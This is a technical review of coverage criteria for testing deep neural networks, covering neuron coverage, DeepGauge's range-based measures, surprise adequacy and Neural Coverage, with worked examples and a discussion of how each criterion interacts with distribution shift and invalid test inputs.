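# Coverage criteria for testing deep neural networks and their relation to distribution shift

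## What do coverage and distribution shift mean for a neural network?

A coverage criterion for a neural network specifies what a set of test inputs (a test suite) must exercise inside the network, and measures how much of it the suite has exercised. The idea comes from code coverage, which does the same for ordinary programs. The first such criterion, neuron coverage, appeared in 2017. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) found 89 relevant papers up to April 2025.

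Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use, as when a self-driving car trained on sunny roads has to drive in fog. It matters for coverage testing because testers usually raise a coverage score by altering inputs, which makes them less like the training data. Some errors found this way reveal a weakness in how the model does its intended task, while others involve only inputs that nobody would ever give it.

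Most of the evidence concerns images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, reviewed 26 papers on choosing test inputs and found that 23 relied mainly on image data.

### From lines of code to neurons

Code coverage rests on a plain piece of logic: a test cannot reveal a bug in a line that it never runs. Suppose a program misbehaves only when its input is the number 0xdeadbeef. The example comes from Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, the paper that introduced neuron coverage. Random testing will almost certainly miss that one number. But a coverage tool will show that the branch handling it never ran, and then the tester knows where to look. (Full coverage is no proof of correctness, of course. A line can run and still be wrong.)

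Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe a few properties a score needs to be useful in this way. Adding tests must never lower the score, so if suite X is part of suite Y, the coverage of X is at most the coverage of Y. The order of the tests must not matter. The score also needs a known maximum, because otherwise nobody can tell when to stop testing.

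Code coverage is nearly useless for testing a neural network. Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain in *TensorFuzz* that a basic network is a series of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every entry. Many of the branches in the underlying software depend on the size of the matrices, which is the same for every input, so the software will often run the same lines and take the same branches for two very different pictures. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tried, a single randomly picked input gave 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons.

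A neuron is a computing unit, and a layer is a row of them. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight learned in training, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, a popular activation function, leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is the neuron's activation. The network predicts the label with the highest number in the last layer.

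*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives an example network with two inputs, each between 0 and 1, and three neurons in its first hidden layer. The first neuron multiplies the inputs by 4 and 1, the second by 0 and −2, and the third by −1 and 1, and the added constants are all zero. The input (0, 1) gives the sums 1, −2 and 1, and hence the activations 1, 0 and 1, which are the input's activation trace for the layer. The input (1, 0) runs the same code but produces the trace 4, 0, 0. No permitted input can raise the second neuron above zero, so even this small network contains something like unreachable code.

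Coverage criteria for neural networks measure which activations the tests produce, rather than which lines of code they run. Neuron coverage, the simplest, counts the neurons whose activation passes a chosen threshold on at least one test. Pei and colleagues justify the analogy with code by arguing that a neuron transforms the output of earlier neurons much as a statement transforms the output of earlier statements. A network has no explicit branches, but a neuron with a low output has little influence on the neurons after it, and one with zero output has none. Their example is a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to red. If the network labels a red-nosed clown a car, ordinary testing will probably miss the error, because so few pictures activate both neurons strongly.

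The analogy between code coverage and neuron coverage is loose. A line of code that no test executes is untested, and a tester can fix that by writing a test that reaches it. A network's mistake can rarely be traced to one neuron, because many weights contribute to every answer. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl ask what it means for a neuron to be covered or not, and what a tester should do about it. Both questions have answers for a program, but for a network, Guo and colleagues call the belief that more coverage uncovers more errors an underlying assumption, and experiments are needed to find out where it holds.

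### The coverage-guided testing loop

Most coverage criteria are useful mainly for guiding a search for test inputs. In ordinary software, this kind of search is called fuzzing. A tool makes random changes to a program's inputs and keeps the changed inputs that reach new code. In 2018, TensorFuzz and *DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues) brought fuzzing to neural networks.

1. **Seed.** The tool picks an input from a pool. At the start the pool holds ordinary examples, such as photographs with known labels.
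2. **Alteration.** The tool changes the seed. TensorFuzz adds random noise to an image, or deletes, inserts or replaces a character in a text. DeepHunter has eight image alterations: contrast, brightness, blur, noise, translation, scaling, shearing and rotation.
3. **Prediction.** The network processes the altered input, and the tool records the answer along with the activations.
4. **Check.** The tool compares the answer with the expected label and puts any mismatch on a list of errors.
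5. **Coverage update.** If the new activations raise the score, the altered input joins the pool and can become a seed in its turn. (In DeepHunter this applies only to inputs that have not already caused an error.)
6. **Retraining.** When the search ends, developers can add the errors, correctly labelled, to the training data and train the network again.

Pei and colleagues built a tool that follows gradients instead of making random changes. They reported that retraining on the inputs it generated improved accuracy by up to 3% compared with retraining on the same number of random or adversarial inputs.

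The check in step 4 causes most of the difficulty because nobody has labelled the altered image. DeepHunter reuses the seed's label, on the assumption that the alteration has not changed the picture's meaning. To make this more likely, it allows only one geometric change in the whole series of alterations leading from the seed to an image, and it limits how many pixels may change and by how much. DeepXplore does not need labels. It runs several networks built for the same task and treats a disagreement as a sign that at least one of them is wrong, so it misses mistakes they all share. It found a driving network that correctly steered left on one picture of a road but steered right into the guardrail on a slightly darker copy.

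Xie and colleagues describe a trade-off in how much to alter an image. Small changes keep the image meaningful but seldom cause an error, while larger changes cause more errors but make those errors more likely to be meaningless.

### Kinds of distribution shift

For an input x with correct label y, P(x) describes how often each kind of input occurs, P(y) how common each label is, and P(y|x) how likely each label is for a given input. Types of distribution shift differ in which of these probabilities change. An input is in-distribution if it resembles data from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from another source or population. In practice, a detector classifies inputs by scoring how unfamiliar they look.

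In a **covariate shift**, P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night. The images are darker, but the correct label for a pedestrian is the same. A camera that starts to blur, or more fog than the designers planned for, causes the same kind of shift.

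In a **label shift**, P(y) changes but P(x|y), the appearance of each class, does not. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained in August to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, using data in which 0.1% of patients have it. In January the same model flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same as before but is more common, so P(y|x) changes. A cough is a much stronger sign of pneumonia during an outbreak than it was in August, so a model that still assumes the August rate may well miss cases.

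Inputs can also come from classes the model never learned, which is often called **semantic shift**. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that encounters a bicycle but has no category for it. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the model should not make a prediction in this case. An ordinary classifier always outputs whichever of its labels scores highest, so it will label the bicycle as something else.

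Papers use these terms inconsistently. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses "label shift" as another name for semantic shift, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists new classes under covariate shift, alongside the case of a model that trained on dog photographs and has to recognise drawings of dogs. The sense a paper uses matters because the shifts behave differently under test. Label shift can occur without any unfamiliar inputs. Any one of the January X-rays could have come from August, so a detector that examines inputs one at a time has nothing to flag, and a coverage score that registers which activations occur, but not how often, should barely change. The testing loop tries to create covariate shift by changing x while holding y fixed.

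### Errors, faults and the goals of testing

An error is an input on which the model's prediction is wrong. A fault is the underlying cause, which may lie in the training data, the design of the model or the software that trained it. A vision model that never saw a night scene in training might misread a thousand of them, which would be a thousand errors from one fault. The distinction matters for a method that generates many variants of the same few seeds, because the errors it finds may share a fault. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that a search for disagreements alone might keep finding the same root cause, which is one of their reasons for pursuing coverage as well.

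Faults in a neural network are hard to identify directly, so researchers infer them. Zhang and colleagues grouped a model's errors into clusters with similar features, retrained the model on 85% of one cluster, and tested it on the rest. For handwritten digits, accuracy rose by 67 percentage points on average on the held-out errors from that cluster, compared with 21 points on errors from other clusters. They conclude that each cluster represents a distinct fault. That seems roughly right, though they tested only three clusters per dataset, and the 21-point gain may mean either that the faults overlap or that retraining on almost any errors helps somewhat.

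Errors also differ in which property of the network they count against. Byun and colleagues distinguish confusing a mule with a donkey from confusing a donkey with a cat because someone has tampered with the picture. The first is a failure of **generalisation**, meaning accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data. The second is a failure of **adversarial robustness**, which requires that no change to the input up to a given size alters the network's answer. Between them is **robustness to corruption or other shift**, meaning how well accuracy holds up under sensor noise or altered brightness, or on data from a later year or another source. Generalisation and robustness to shift are averages over the inputs a network is likely to receive. Adversarial robustness concerns the worst input within the allowed size of change, so a network can do well on both averages and still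 lack it.

Zhang and colleagues found that different kinds of distribution shift had very different effects on accuracy. LeNet-5, a small and old digit classifier, labelled 98.68% of the original test images correctly. Its accuracy was 92.07% on a test set in which half the images were corrupted, and 50.06% on one in which half were adversarial. If its accuracy on the unaltered halves stayed the same, the network labelled about 85% of the corrupted images and between 1% and 2% of the adversarial ones correctly. Accuracy was almost unchanged, at 98.97%, on a test set in which zeros and ones were heavily overrepresented (a label shift).

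Byun and colleagues complain that many testing papers don't clearly distinguish these goals, and that nobody knew whether adversarial robustness was correlated with performance in ordinary conditions. An error count means little unless we know which goal the errors relate to.

### When the altered image means nothing

The loop depends on the altered input still having a correct label. Huang and colleagues include this requirement by defining an error as a "legitimate" input on which the network and a human disagree. Once an image is too distorted for a human to label, there is no human judgement to compare with the network's output. The change is then more than covariate shift, because the seed's label no longer applies to the image.

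Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) point out in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* that a typical software component first checks whether its input is valid and sends invalid input to separate error-handling code, so any coverage from invalid input stays in that code. A neural network has no such separation, so valid and invalid images pass through largely the same neurons.

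Dola and colleagues measured the effect on LeNet-1, a digit classifier with only 52 neurons. They used images generated by DeepXplore and a separate model of the training data to judge which images were valid. The valid images covered 69.2% of the neurons. The invalid ones covered slightly fewer on their own, but they reached some neurons that the valid ones missed, and adding them raised the total to 80.8%. Across three test generators, an average of 42% of the generated tests were invalid. Adding a test must never lower a coverage score, so invalid images cannot count against a test suite.

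Suppose a black rectangle hides most of a handwritten 7. The network must still output a digit, which will quite likely differ from the original image's label, and a few neurons may exceed their thresholds for the first time. The testing loop then records an error and a gain in coverage, but neither measures how well the network will read addresses on a postal service's envelopes.

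## How is coverage computed for individual neurons?

To compute a coverage score, a tester runs every input in the test suite through the network and records each neuron's activation in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. A coverage criterion is a rule for turning that table into a percentage. Criteria differ mainly in what counts as exercising a neuron.

### Neuron coverage

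Neuron coverage needs one number from the tester, the threshold t that a neuron's activation must pass on at least one test. Write N for the set of neurons, T for the test suite, φ(x, n) for the activation of neuron n on input x, and vertical bars for "the number of". Then:

NC(T) = |{n in N : φ(x, n) > t for at least one x in T}| / |N|

The formula printed in DeepXplore has "for all x", but the text makes it clear that one input is enough to cover a neuron. In Pei and colleagues' example, a picture of a red car raises five of a network's eight neurons above zero, for a score of 62.5%. The threshold t does not depend on the training data and is the same for every neuron. Pei and colleagues used 0 in their main experiments and 0.75 when they compared neuron coverage with code coverage.

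A single threshold is awkward when some layers produce much larger numbers than others. Pei and colleagues therefore rescale each layer's activations to run from 0 to 1. For each input, they subtract the layer's lowest activation and divide by the difference between its highest and lowest.

After rescaling, a neuron passes a high threshold if it is among the strongest in its layer, even if the whole layer is weakly active. In Huang and colleagues' small example network, the first three neurons compute 4a + b, −2b and −a + b from the inputs a and b before the ReLU step. The input (0, 0.1) gives activations of 0.1, 0 and 0.1, which rescale to 1, 0 and 1, so the third neuron passes a threshold of 0.75. The input (0.2, 1) gives 1.8, 0 and 0.8, which rescale to 1, 0 and 0.44. The third neuron now falls below the threshold, although it is eight times as active as before. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues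 (2018) object more generally in *DeepGauge* that the same rescaled value means different things on different inputs.

### Saturation

With a threshold of 0, neuron coverage reaches its maximum after only a few inputs. In *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, Sekhon and Fleming (2019) ran the DeepXplore code on LeNet-1 and found that two test inputs were enough for 100% coverage. They attribute this to most inputs activating all of the network's neurons. They also cite an experiment by Sun and colleagues in which 25 random inputs came close to 100%. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Sun, Huang and colleagues call the criterion too weak because a few training inputs can achieve full coverage.

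The rescaling probably contributes, because at a threshold of 0 an input covers every neuron in a layer except those with the lowest activation. If all the activations in the layer differ, only one neuron is left uncovered, and a second input will cover it if a different neuron has the lowest activation.

Once coverage reaches 100%, it can no longer guide the search for new test inputs. But Sekhon and Fleming kept finding inputs on which similar networks disagreed long after LeNet-1 had reached full coverage.

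A high threshold has the opposite effect. At 0.75, Pei and colleagues found that ten random images covered between 26% and 33% of the neurons in three LeNet digit classifiers, and at most 1.5% in three classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The digits came from MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. All 10,000 test images together covered only 57.7% of the neurons in LeNet-1. (Sekhon and Fleming report an average of 30.5% for ten random inputs at a threshold of 0, which is hard to square with their two-input result. It is exactly the average of Pei and colleagues' three MNIST figures at 0.75, so the stated threshold is probably a slip.)

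In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) varied the threshold while keeping the networks and their standard test sets fixed. The networks included ResNet20, which classifies small colour photographs, and TinyTaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position relative to the centre line of a runway.

| Neuron coverage (%) | t = 0 | t = 0.2 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 |
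|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 100 | 62 | 31 | 24 |
| LeNet-5 | 96 | 86 | 74 | 67 |
| ResNet20 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 14 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 68 | 68 | 62 | 53 |

On the same 10,000 images, LeNet-1 looks slightly better tested than LeNet-5 at a threshold of 0 but much worse tested at 0.75. ResNet20's coverage drops from 99% to 14% between two thresholds that a tester might choose more or less arbitrarily.

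Stating the threshold isn't enough to make scores comparable between papers. With a threshold of 0.75, Pei and colleagues measured 57.7% coverage for LeNet-1 on the MNIST test set, while Usman and colleagues measured 24%. The two teams used separately trained copies of the network, one with 98.3% accuracy and the other with 90.6%. They also seem to have counted different things as neurons. Pei and colleagues list 52 neurons for LeNet-1, but Usman and colleagues' percentages for it are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests they counted 42.

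Neuron coverage also depends on the activation function. Huang and colleagues note that it was designed primarily for ReLU networks, though they think it is easy to adapt. With ReLU, a threshold of 0 separates neurons that influence the next layer from neurons that don't. Sigmoid outputs are always between 0 and 1 and never reach 0, so without rescaling, any single input to a sigmoid network would give 100% coverage at that threshold. Tanh outputs range between −1 and 1. An output of −0.9 affects the next layer as much as one of 0.9 does, but no positive threshold would count it.

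### Limits taken from the training data

Ma and colleagues also object to using one threshold for neurons that behave very differently. If a neuron's activations are always small and hardly vary, a threshold that is slightly too high makes the neuron impossible to cover. They instead give each neuron its own limits by running the training set through the trained network and recording the neuron's lowest and highest activations, low(n) and high(n). They call the range between these limits the major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region.

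**k-multisection neuron coverage** divides the range from low(n) to high(n) into k equal sections and counts how many of them the tests reach. If S(n, i) is the i-th section of neuron n, then:

KMNC(T, k) = |{(n, i) : φ(x, n) lies in S(n, i) for at least one x in T}| / (k × |N|)

**Neuron boundary coverage** and **strong neuron activation coverage** use the same two limits but count activations outside them. Let U be the number of neurons that at least one test pushes above high(n), and L the number that at least one test pushes below low(n). Each neuron has two outer regions, so:

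NBC(T) = (U + L) / (2 × |N|)

Strong neuron activation coverage keeps only the upper region, on the theory that unusually active neurons carry the most useful information:

SNAC(T) = U / |N|

**Top-k neuron coverage** also comes from DeepGauge but takes no limits from the training data. A test covers the k most active neurons in each layer, whatever their activations are:

TKNC(T, k) = |{n in N : n is among the k most active in its layer for at least one x in T}| / |N|

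Top-k coverage also saturates quickly. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019) point out in *DeepGini* that every input covers the same number of neurons under this rule, and that about 1% of a test set is enough to match the coverage of the whole set. Ma and colleagues also count the distinct combinations of top-k neurons across all layers, but that count saturates too slowly. On VGG-19, a large ImageNet classifier, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 different combinations even with k set to 1, so almost any new photograph would raise the count.

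### A worked example

Suppose a neuron's activations ranged from 0 to 2 on the training data, and k is 4. The sections are 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1, 1 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2. Three tests give activations of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.7. The first two fall in the first section and the third in the last, so the tests cover two of the four sections and the neuron's k-multisection coverage is 50%. Another test at 0.4 wouldn't raise the coverage, but an input that produces an activation between 0.5 and 1.5 would.

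If a test with an activation of 2.6 is added, k-multisection coverage stays at 50% because 2.6 lies outside all four sections. The new test does cover the upper region, since no training input took the neuron above 2. This raises the neuron's strong activation coverage from 0 to 100% and its boundary coverage from 0 to 50%.

The other half of the boundary score would require an activation below 0, which a ReLU neuron cannot produce. Ma and colleagues suggest that this is why strong activation coverage was usually higher than boundary coverage in their experiments. On VGG-19, ordinary test photographs covered the upper region of 4.6% of neurons. The boundary score was 2.8%, which implies that the photographs covered the lower region of only about 1%. Some networks may therefore be unable to reach a boundary score of 60%, and the tester does not know the highest score they can reach.

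### Filling the range and leaving it

A tool guided by k-multisection coverage keeps an altered image if it fills a gap in the range of neuron activations that the training data spanned, while a tool guided by boundary coverage keeps one that pushes some neuron's activation outside that range. Boundary coverage therefore selects directly for one kind of difference from the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Rossolini and colleagues that uses much the same measurement to monitor a network in operation. The further activations fall outside their training ranges, the less confidence the monitor assigns to the input.

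Ma and colleagues added adversarial images, which are ordinary images with small changes chosen to cause errors. On ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, these images raised strong activation coverage from 4.7% to 13.1% and k-multisection coverage, with k at 10,000, from 22.8% to 29.6%. Neuron coverage hardly changed, which Ma and colleagues consider a weakness because a useful criterion should distinguish inputs the network classifies correctly from those it misclassifies.

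The enlarged test suite had twice as many images, which weakens that comparison. Each input puts a neuron into at most one section, so 5,000 images can cover at most half of a neuron's 10,000 sections, while 10,000 images could in principle cover them all. Adding 5,000 ordinary photographs would surely have raised the score too. A fair test would compare the adversarial images with the same number of ordinary ones.

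Ordinary images also produce activations outside the training range by chance. Suppose that MNIST's 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images come from the same source. For any given neuron, the image that produces the highest activation is then equally likely to be any of the 70,000, so the chance that it is a test image is one in seven, or about 14%. (The symmetry isn't perfect, because the network learned from the training images.) We should therefore expect the test set to cover the upper region of roughly 14% of neurons even without distribution shift. Ma and colleagues measured 13.5% for LeNet-4 and 14.9% for LeNet-5, but 38.5% for LeNet-1, which is a tiny network.

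Most of these crossings are slight. When Ma and colleagues raised each neuron's upper limit by half a standard deviation of its activations, the score for LeNet-4 fell from 13.5% to 1.4%. So a boundary score depends on how many training images are used to set the limits, how many test images are used, and how much margin the tester adds, as well as on how unusual the test images are.

Chance doesn't explain why the networks responded more strongly to ImageNet photographs they had not been trained on. With 5,000 test photographs and more than a million training photographs, chance would produce a score of under half a percent, but VGG-19 and ResNet-50 both scored above 4.5%.

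Usman and colleagues obtained much lower strong activation scores on MNIST, about 1% for all three LeNets. They concluded that the test images are distributed very much like the training images. The conclusion is reasonable, but under the original definition a close match should produce a score of about 14%. Their tool probably sets wider limits, or its score differs in some other way.

### Ordinary values in a new combination

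Activations outside a neuron's training range can't raise k-multisection coverage, but very unfamiliar inputs still can, because all their activations may fall within that range.

Suppose two neurons, perhaps one that responds to wheels and one that responds to headlights, always rise together from 0 to 1 in training. An altered image with headlights but no wheels then produces the pair (0, 1). Each value is ordinary for its neuron, but the pair never occurred in the training data. If the test suite already includes the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), the new image adds nothing to neuron coverage at any threshold, reaches no new section of either neuron's range, and crosses no boundary. A tester who relies on those scores would discard the only test that shows how the network handles the new combination.

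There are far more combinations of sections across neurons than there are sections. With k = 4, the 52 neurons of LeNet-1 have 208 sections, and four inputs could cover them all if each input put every neuron into a different section from the other three. But there are 4⁵², or about 2 × 10³¹, ways to choose one section for every neuron.

Conversely, a tool can fill the range with meaningless images. For example, it can fade gradually from the training image that gives a neuron its lowest activation to the one that gives its highest. In a standard network, the activation changes continuously with the pixels, so it passes through every value in between, and small enough steps cover all k sections. Most of the intermediate images are double exposures, such as a faint 3 over a faint 8, but they count toward coverage as much as real digits do.

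Some researchers responded by scoring neurons in groups. Sun and colleagues consider pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. Two test inputs cover a pair if both neurons switch on or off between the inputs and no other neuron in the earlier layer does. The idea comes from a criterion for aviation software that requires tests to show that each condition can affect a decision on its own. Sun and colleagues prove that their criterion is stricter than neuron coverage, since a test suite that leaves any neuron inactive cannot cover every pair.

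Sekhon and Fleming use groups of three neurons, two from one layer and one from the next, and require each pair within a group to take all four combinations of on and off. LeNet-5 has 651,720 such groups. Averaged over three LeNets, 550 inputs from a guided search covered 98.5% of neurons but scored only 31% on the new measure. The new measure saturates much less easily, and an image that produced (0, 1) would now count.

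But these criteria can also push the tester away from the training data. If two neurons in a layer always switch together on real images, no two real images can satisfy Sun and colleagues' rule for either neuron, because the rule requires one to switch while the other stays the same. To satisfy it, the tester has to create an image that separates the two neurons. That image might be a car with its wheels hidden by snow, which the network ought to recognise, or a meaningless pattern of pixels. Both give the same on/off pattern, so telling them apart requires measuring how close the whole activation trace is to those of the training data, as surprise adequacy and some of the layer-wise criteria do.

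## Can a coverage criterion take account of the whole data distribution?

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, proposed comparing whole activation traces instead of counting neurons. They argue that counting loses information. Boundary coverage, for example, records that an activation left its training range, but not how far it went. Their measure, surprise adequacy, scores each input by how much its trace differs from those of the training data. They think a good test should be surprising, but not so surprising that it is irrelevant to the task.

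### Two ways to measure surprise

**Likelihood-based surprise** (LSA) estimates how common traces like the new one were in training. The method centres a small bell curve on each training trace and averages the heights of all the curves at the new trace. Write a(x) for the trace of input x, K for the bell curve, and |R| for the number of inputs in the training set R. Then:

f(x) = (1 / |R|) × Σ K(a(x) − a(r)), summed over every r in R

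LSA(x) = −log f(x)

The minus sign turns a low density into a high score. With natural logarithms, a trace scores about 6.9 points higher if the density around it is a thousand times lower.

When the network is a classifier, Kim, Feldt and Yoo compare the new input only with training inputs that the network gave the same label, because an image can look ordinary overall and still be a strange example of the digit 3. They also restrict the calculation to one layer and leave out neurons that hardly vary, since using every neuron in the network isn't computationally feasible.

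**Distance-based surprise** (DSA) needs no density estimate. Let r₁ be the training input with the closest trace to x among those with the same predicted label. Let r₂ be the training input closest to r₁ among those with any other predicted label. Then, with double bars for straight-line distance:

DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(r₁)‖ / ‖a(r₁) − a(r₂)‖

The denominator scales the distance relative to the gap between classes. This version doesn't apply to a network that outputs a steering angle, because such a network has no classes.

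Suppose the two neurons that respond to wheels and headlights produce the trace (1, 1) for training photographs of cars and (0, 0) for those without vehicles. The network labels a new image with headlights but no wheels, whose trace is (0, 1), as a car. This trace is at a distance of 1 from the nearest car trace, which is 1.41 from the nearest non-car trace. Dividing the first distance by the second gives a distance-based surprise adequacy (DSA) of 0.71. A more typical car with the trace (0.9, 1) would score only 0.07. Surprise adequacy therefore detects the new combination, which the neuron-level criteria miss.

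With only these two neurons, a meaningless pattern could still get the same score as a car whose wheels are hidden by snow. A full layer has many more neurons, and the pattern will probably disturb more of them than the car will.

### How reliably surprise picks out unfamiliar images

In *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021) mixed the MNIST test images with altered versions. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen altered image has a higher surprise score than a randomly chosen original, which would be 0.5 by guessing, and averaged the results over 100 networks.

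| | Adversarial images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Distance-based surprise | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Likelihood-based surprise | 0.92 | 0.78 |

The corruptions were realistic, such as a change in contrast or an extra mark on the picture, so surprise is less reliable on the images a digit reader is more likely to receive.

The 100 networks had the same design and training data and differed only through the randomness of training. The likelihood-based result for adversarial images still ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, so surprise may work noticeably better or worse after a developer retrains a network.

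The choice of layer can matter far more. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used five methods to make adversarial images of digits. For the Carlini and Wagner method, likelihood-based surprise scored 0.99 in an early layer but 0.38 in the last hidden layer. In that last layer, the adversarial images were typically less surprising than ordinary ones. No layer was best for every method and network.

Distance-based surprise is also slow because it compares each test with the whole training set. Weiss and colleagues rewrote the code and cut the time for 10,000 digits on a laptop from nearly five minutes to 13 seconds. They also found that a random third of the training data detected adversarial images almost as well as the full set.

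### Surprise coverage and its upper limit

To score a whole test suite, Kim, Feldt and Yoo divide the range from 0 to an upper limit U into n equal buckets, and count how many of them the tests reach. With SA for either kind of surprise:

SC(T) = |{i : U(i − 1)/n < SA(x) ≤ Ui/n for at least one x in T}| / n

The upper limit, U, is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising. Kim, Feldt and Yoo give the example of a traffic sign shown to a classifier of animal photographs, which may be very surprising but is irrelevant to the task. An input whose surprise exceeds U adds nothing to surprise coverage, so U works as a crude out-of-distribution threshold.

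Kim, Feldt and Yoo set the upper limit, U, by hand. For likelihood-based surprise, they chose 2,000 for a digit classifier, 100 for a classifier of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 150 and 5 for two driving networks. The coverage score depends on U. Suppose a test suite fills every bucket up to a surprise of 500 and none above it. Its coverage is 25% if U is 2,000, 50% if U is 1,000 and 100% if U is 500. A tester can therefore compare two suites' scores only if both were measured with the same network, layer, limit and number of buckets.

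Surprise coverage also does not record the direction in which an input differs from the training data. An image with wheels but no headlights, (1, 0), has the same DSA of 0.71 as the one with headlights but no wheels. Whichever image is added to the suite second does not raise the score, although the two test different things.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo started with the 10,000 MNIST test images and added 1,000 adversarial images from each of the five methods in turn. Likelihood-based surprise coverage rose from 29.5% to 62.0%, while neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. The last batch, from the Carlini and Wagner method, added just 0.1 points to surprise coverage. A small gain was to be expected, because Kim and colleagues computed coverage from the last hidden layer, where those images had looked more ordinary than the originals.

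They also tested Dave-2, a network that predicts steering angles from camera images. Adding 700 images with a black rectangle over part of the scene raised surprise coverage from 30% to 42%. Another 700 with several rectangles added nothing, and 700 with altered lighting raised it to 76%. The single rectangle and the altered lighting both raised coverage, even though a driving network has to cope with changes in light and will rarely meet a black rectangle over the road.

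### Neural Coverage

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, measure how widely the tests spread the activations within each layer. They call their criterion Neural Coverage, or NLC, and presented it in 2023 at ICSE, a major software engineering conference. In their view the basic unit of a network is the layer, because its neurons respond to an input together. They set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion:

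1. It describes activations as continuous numbers, without sorting them into states such as on and off.
2. It takes account of correlations between neurons.
3. It reflects how the activations in a layer are distributed.
4. It responds to density, meaning which activations are common and which are rare.
5. It can use information from the training data.
6. Software can compute it with matrix operations, which run fast on modern hardware.
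7. Updating the score for a new test is cheap.
8. The tester has no settings to choose.

Yuan and colleagues judged that none of twelve earlier criteria met all eight requirements. Distance-based surprise coverage, for example, fails the seventh because it compares each new test with all the training data. They found that scoring one test suite on ImageNet this way took over 12 hours.

Neural Coverage uses variance and covariance. The variance of a neuron is the average squared difference between its activation and its mean. The covariance of neurons i and j is:

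c(i, j) = average over the tests of (φ(x, i) − mean of i) × (φ(x, j) − mean of j)

It is positive if the two neurons tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. A layer of m neurons has m × m of these values, which together form its covariance matrix. Neural Coverage averages their sizes, ignoring the signs, and adds up the results for all layers:

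NLC(T) = Σ over layers of (1 / m²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |c(i, j)|

The tester can start with the covariances of the training data and see how much the test suite raises the score.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether their score reflects the diversity of a test suite. For each network they compared the original CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images with two suites made by adding slight random noise to just 100 images, one containing 10,000 noisy copies and the other 100,000. They took it as given that the original test set was the most diverse and the 10,000 copies the least. These are the increases over the training data for ResNet50:

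| | Original test set | 100,000 noisy copies | 10,000 noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Coverage | 1.03 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| k-multisection coverage, k = 100 (percentage points) | 8.5 | 28.4 | 27.0 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage (buckets) | 44 | 69 | 83 |

Only Neural Coverage gives the expected order. Noise raised the other two scores by making images less like the training data, even though it added no new content.

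In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues made small adversarial changes to 1,000 test images, keeping only changes that did not alter the network's answers. On ResNet50, these images filled 463 new buckets of distance-based surprise coverage, while the whole test set of 10,000 images had filled only 146. This result agrees with the first and is fairly strong evidence that surprise coverage responds to unfamiliarity itself, even when the network makes no new mistakes.

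They also used each criterion to guide a search for errors. On CIFAR-10, the search guided by Neural Coverage produced 10,000 images, of which ResNet50 misclassified 8,716. Random alteration produced 4,730 errors among 10,000 images. The search kept 10 images when guided by boundary coverage and none when guided by k-multisection coverage. The k-multisection result is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that ordinary test images raised that coverage by 8.5 points on the same network. The comparison with random alteration is therefore more informative than the comparison with those two criteria.

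### The 2026 critique

Kim and colleagues challenged Neural Coverage at the same conference in 2026. Two of the five, Jinhan Kim and Shin Yoo, had introduced surprise adequacy. They mainly object that Neural Coverage isn't really a coverage criterion, because adding a test can lower the score, the order of the tests matters, and the score has no maximum.

Suppose two tests give a neuron activations of +10 and −10. The mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25) / 4 = 62.5, even though the larger suite still includes both original tests.

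Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall when an input is added, so they update the score only when it rises and otherwise leave the new input out of the calculation. But this makes the score depend on the order of the tests. If four tests have the values +10, −10, +5 and −5, in that order, the score is 100 because the last two are left out. If +5 and −5 come first, the score starts at 25 and rises to 62.5 when the other two are added.

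The critics measured the size of this effect by shuffling the standard test sets 20 times for each of three networks. The lowest score was 0.84% to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10, and 7.46% to 10.42% below it on ImageNet. Gaps of this size hardly affect a comparison between real photographs and noisy copies, where the scores differed by a factor of two or more. They matter much more to a developer who wants to know whether a slightly larger test suite is better than the old one.

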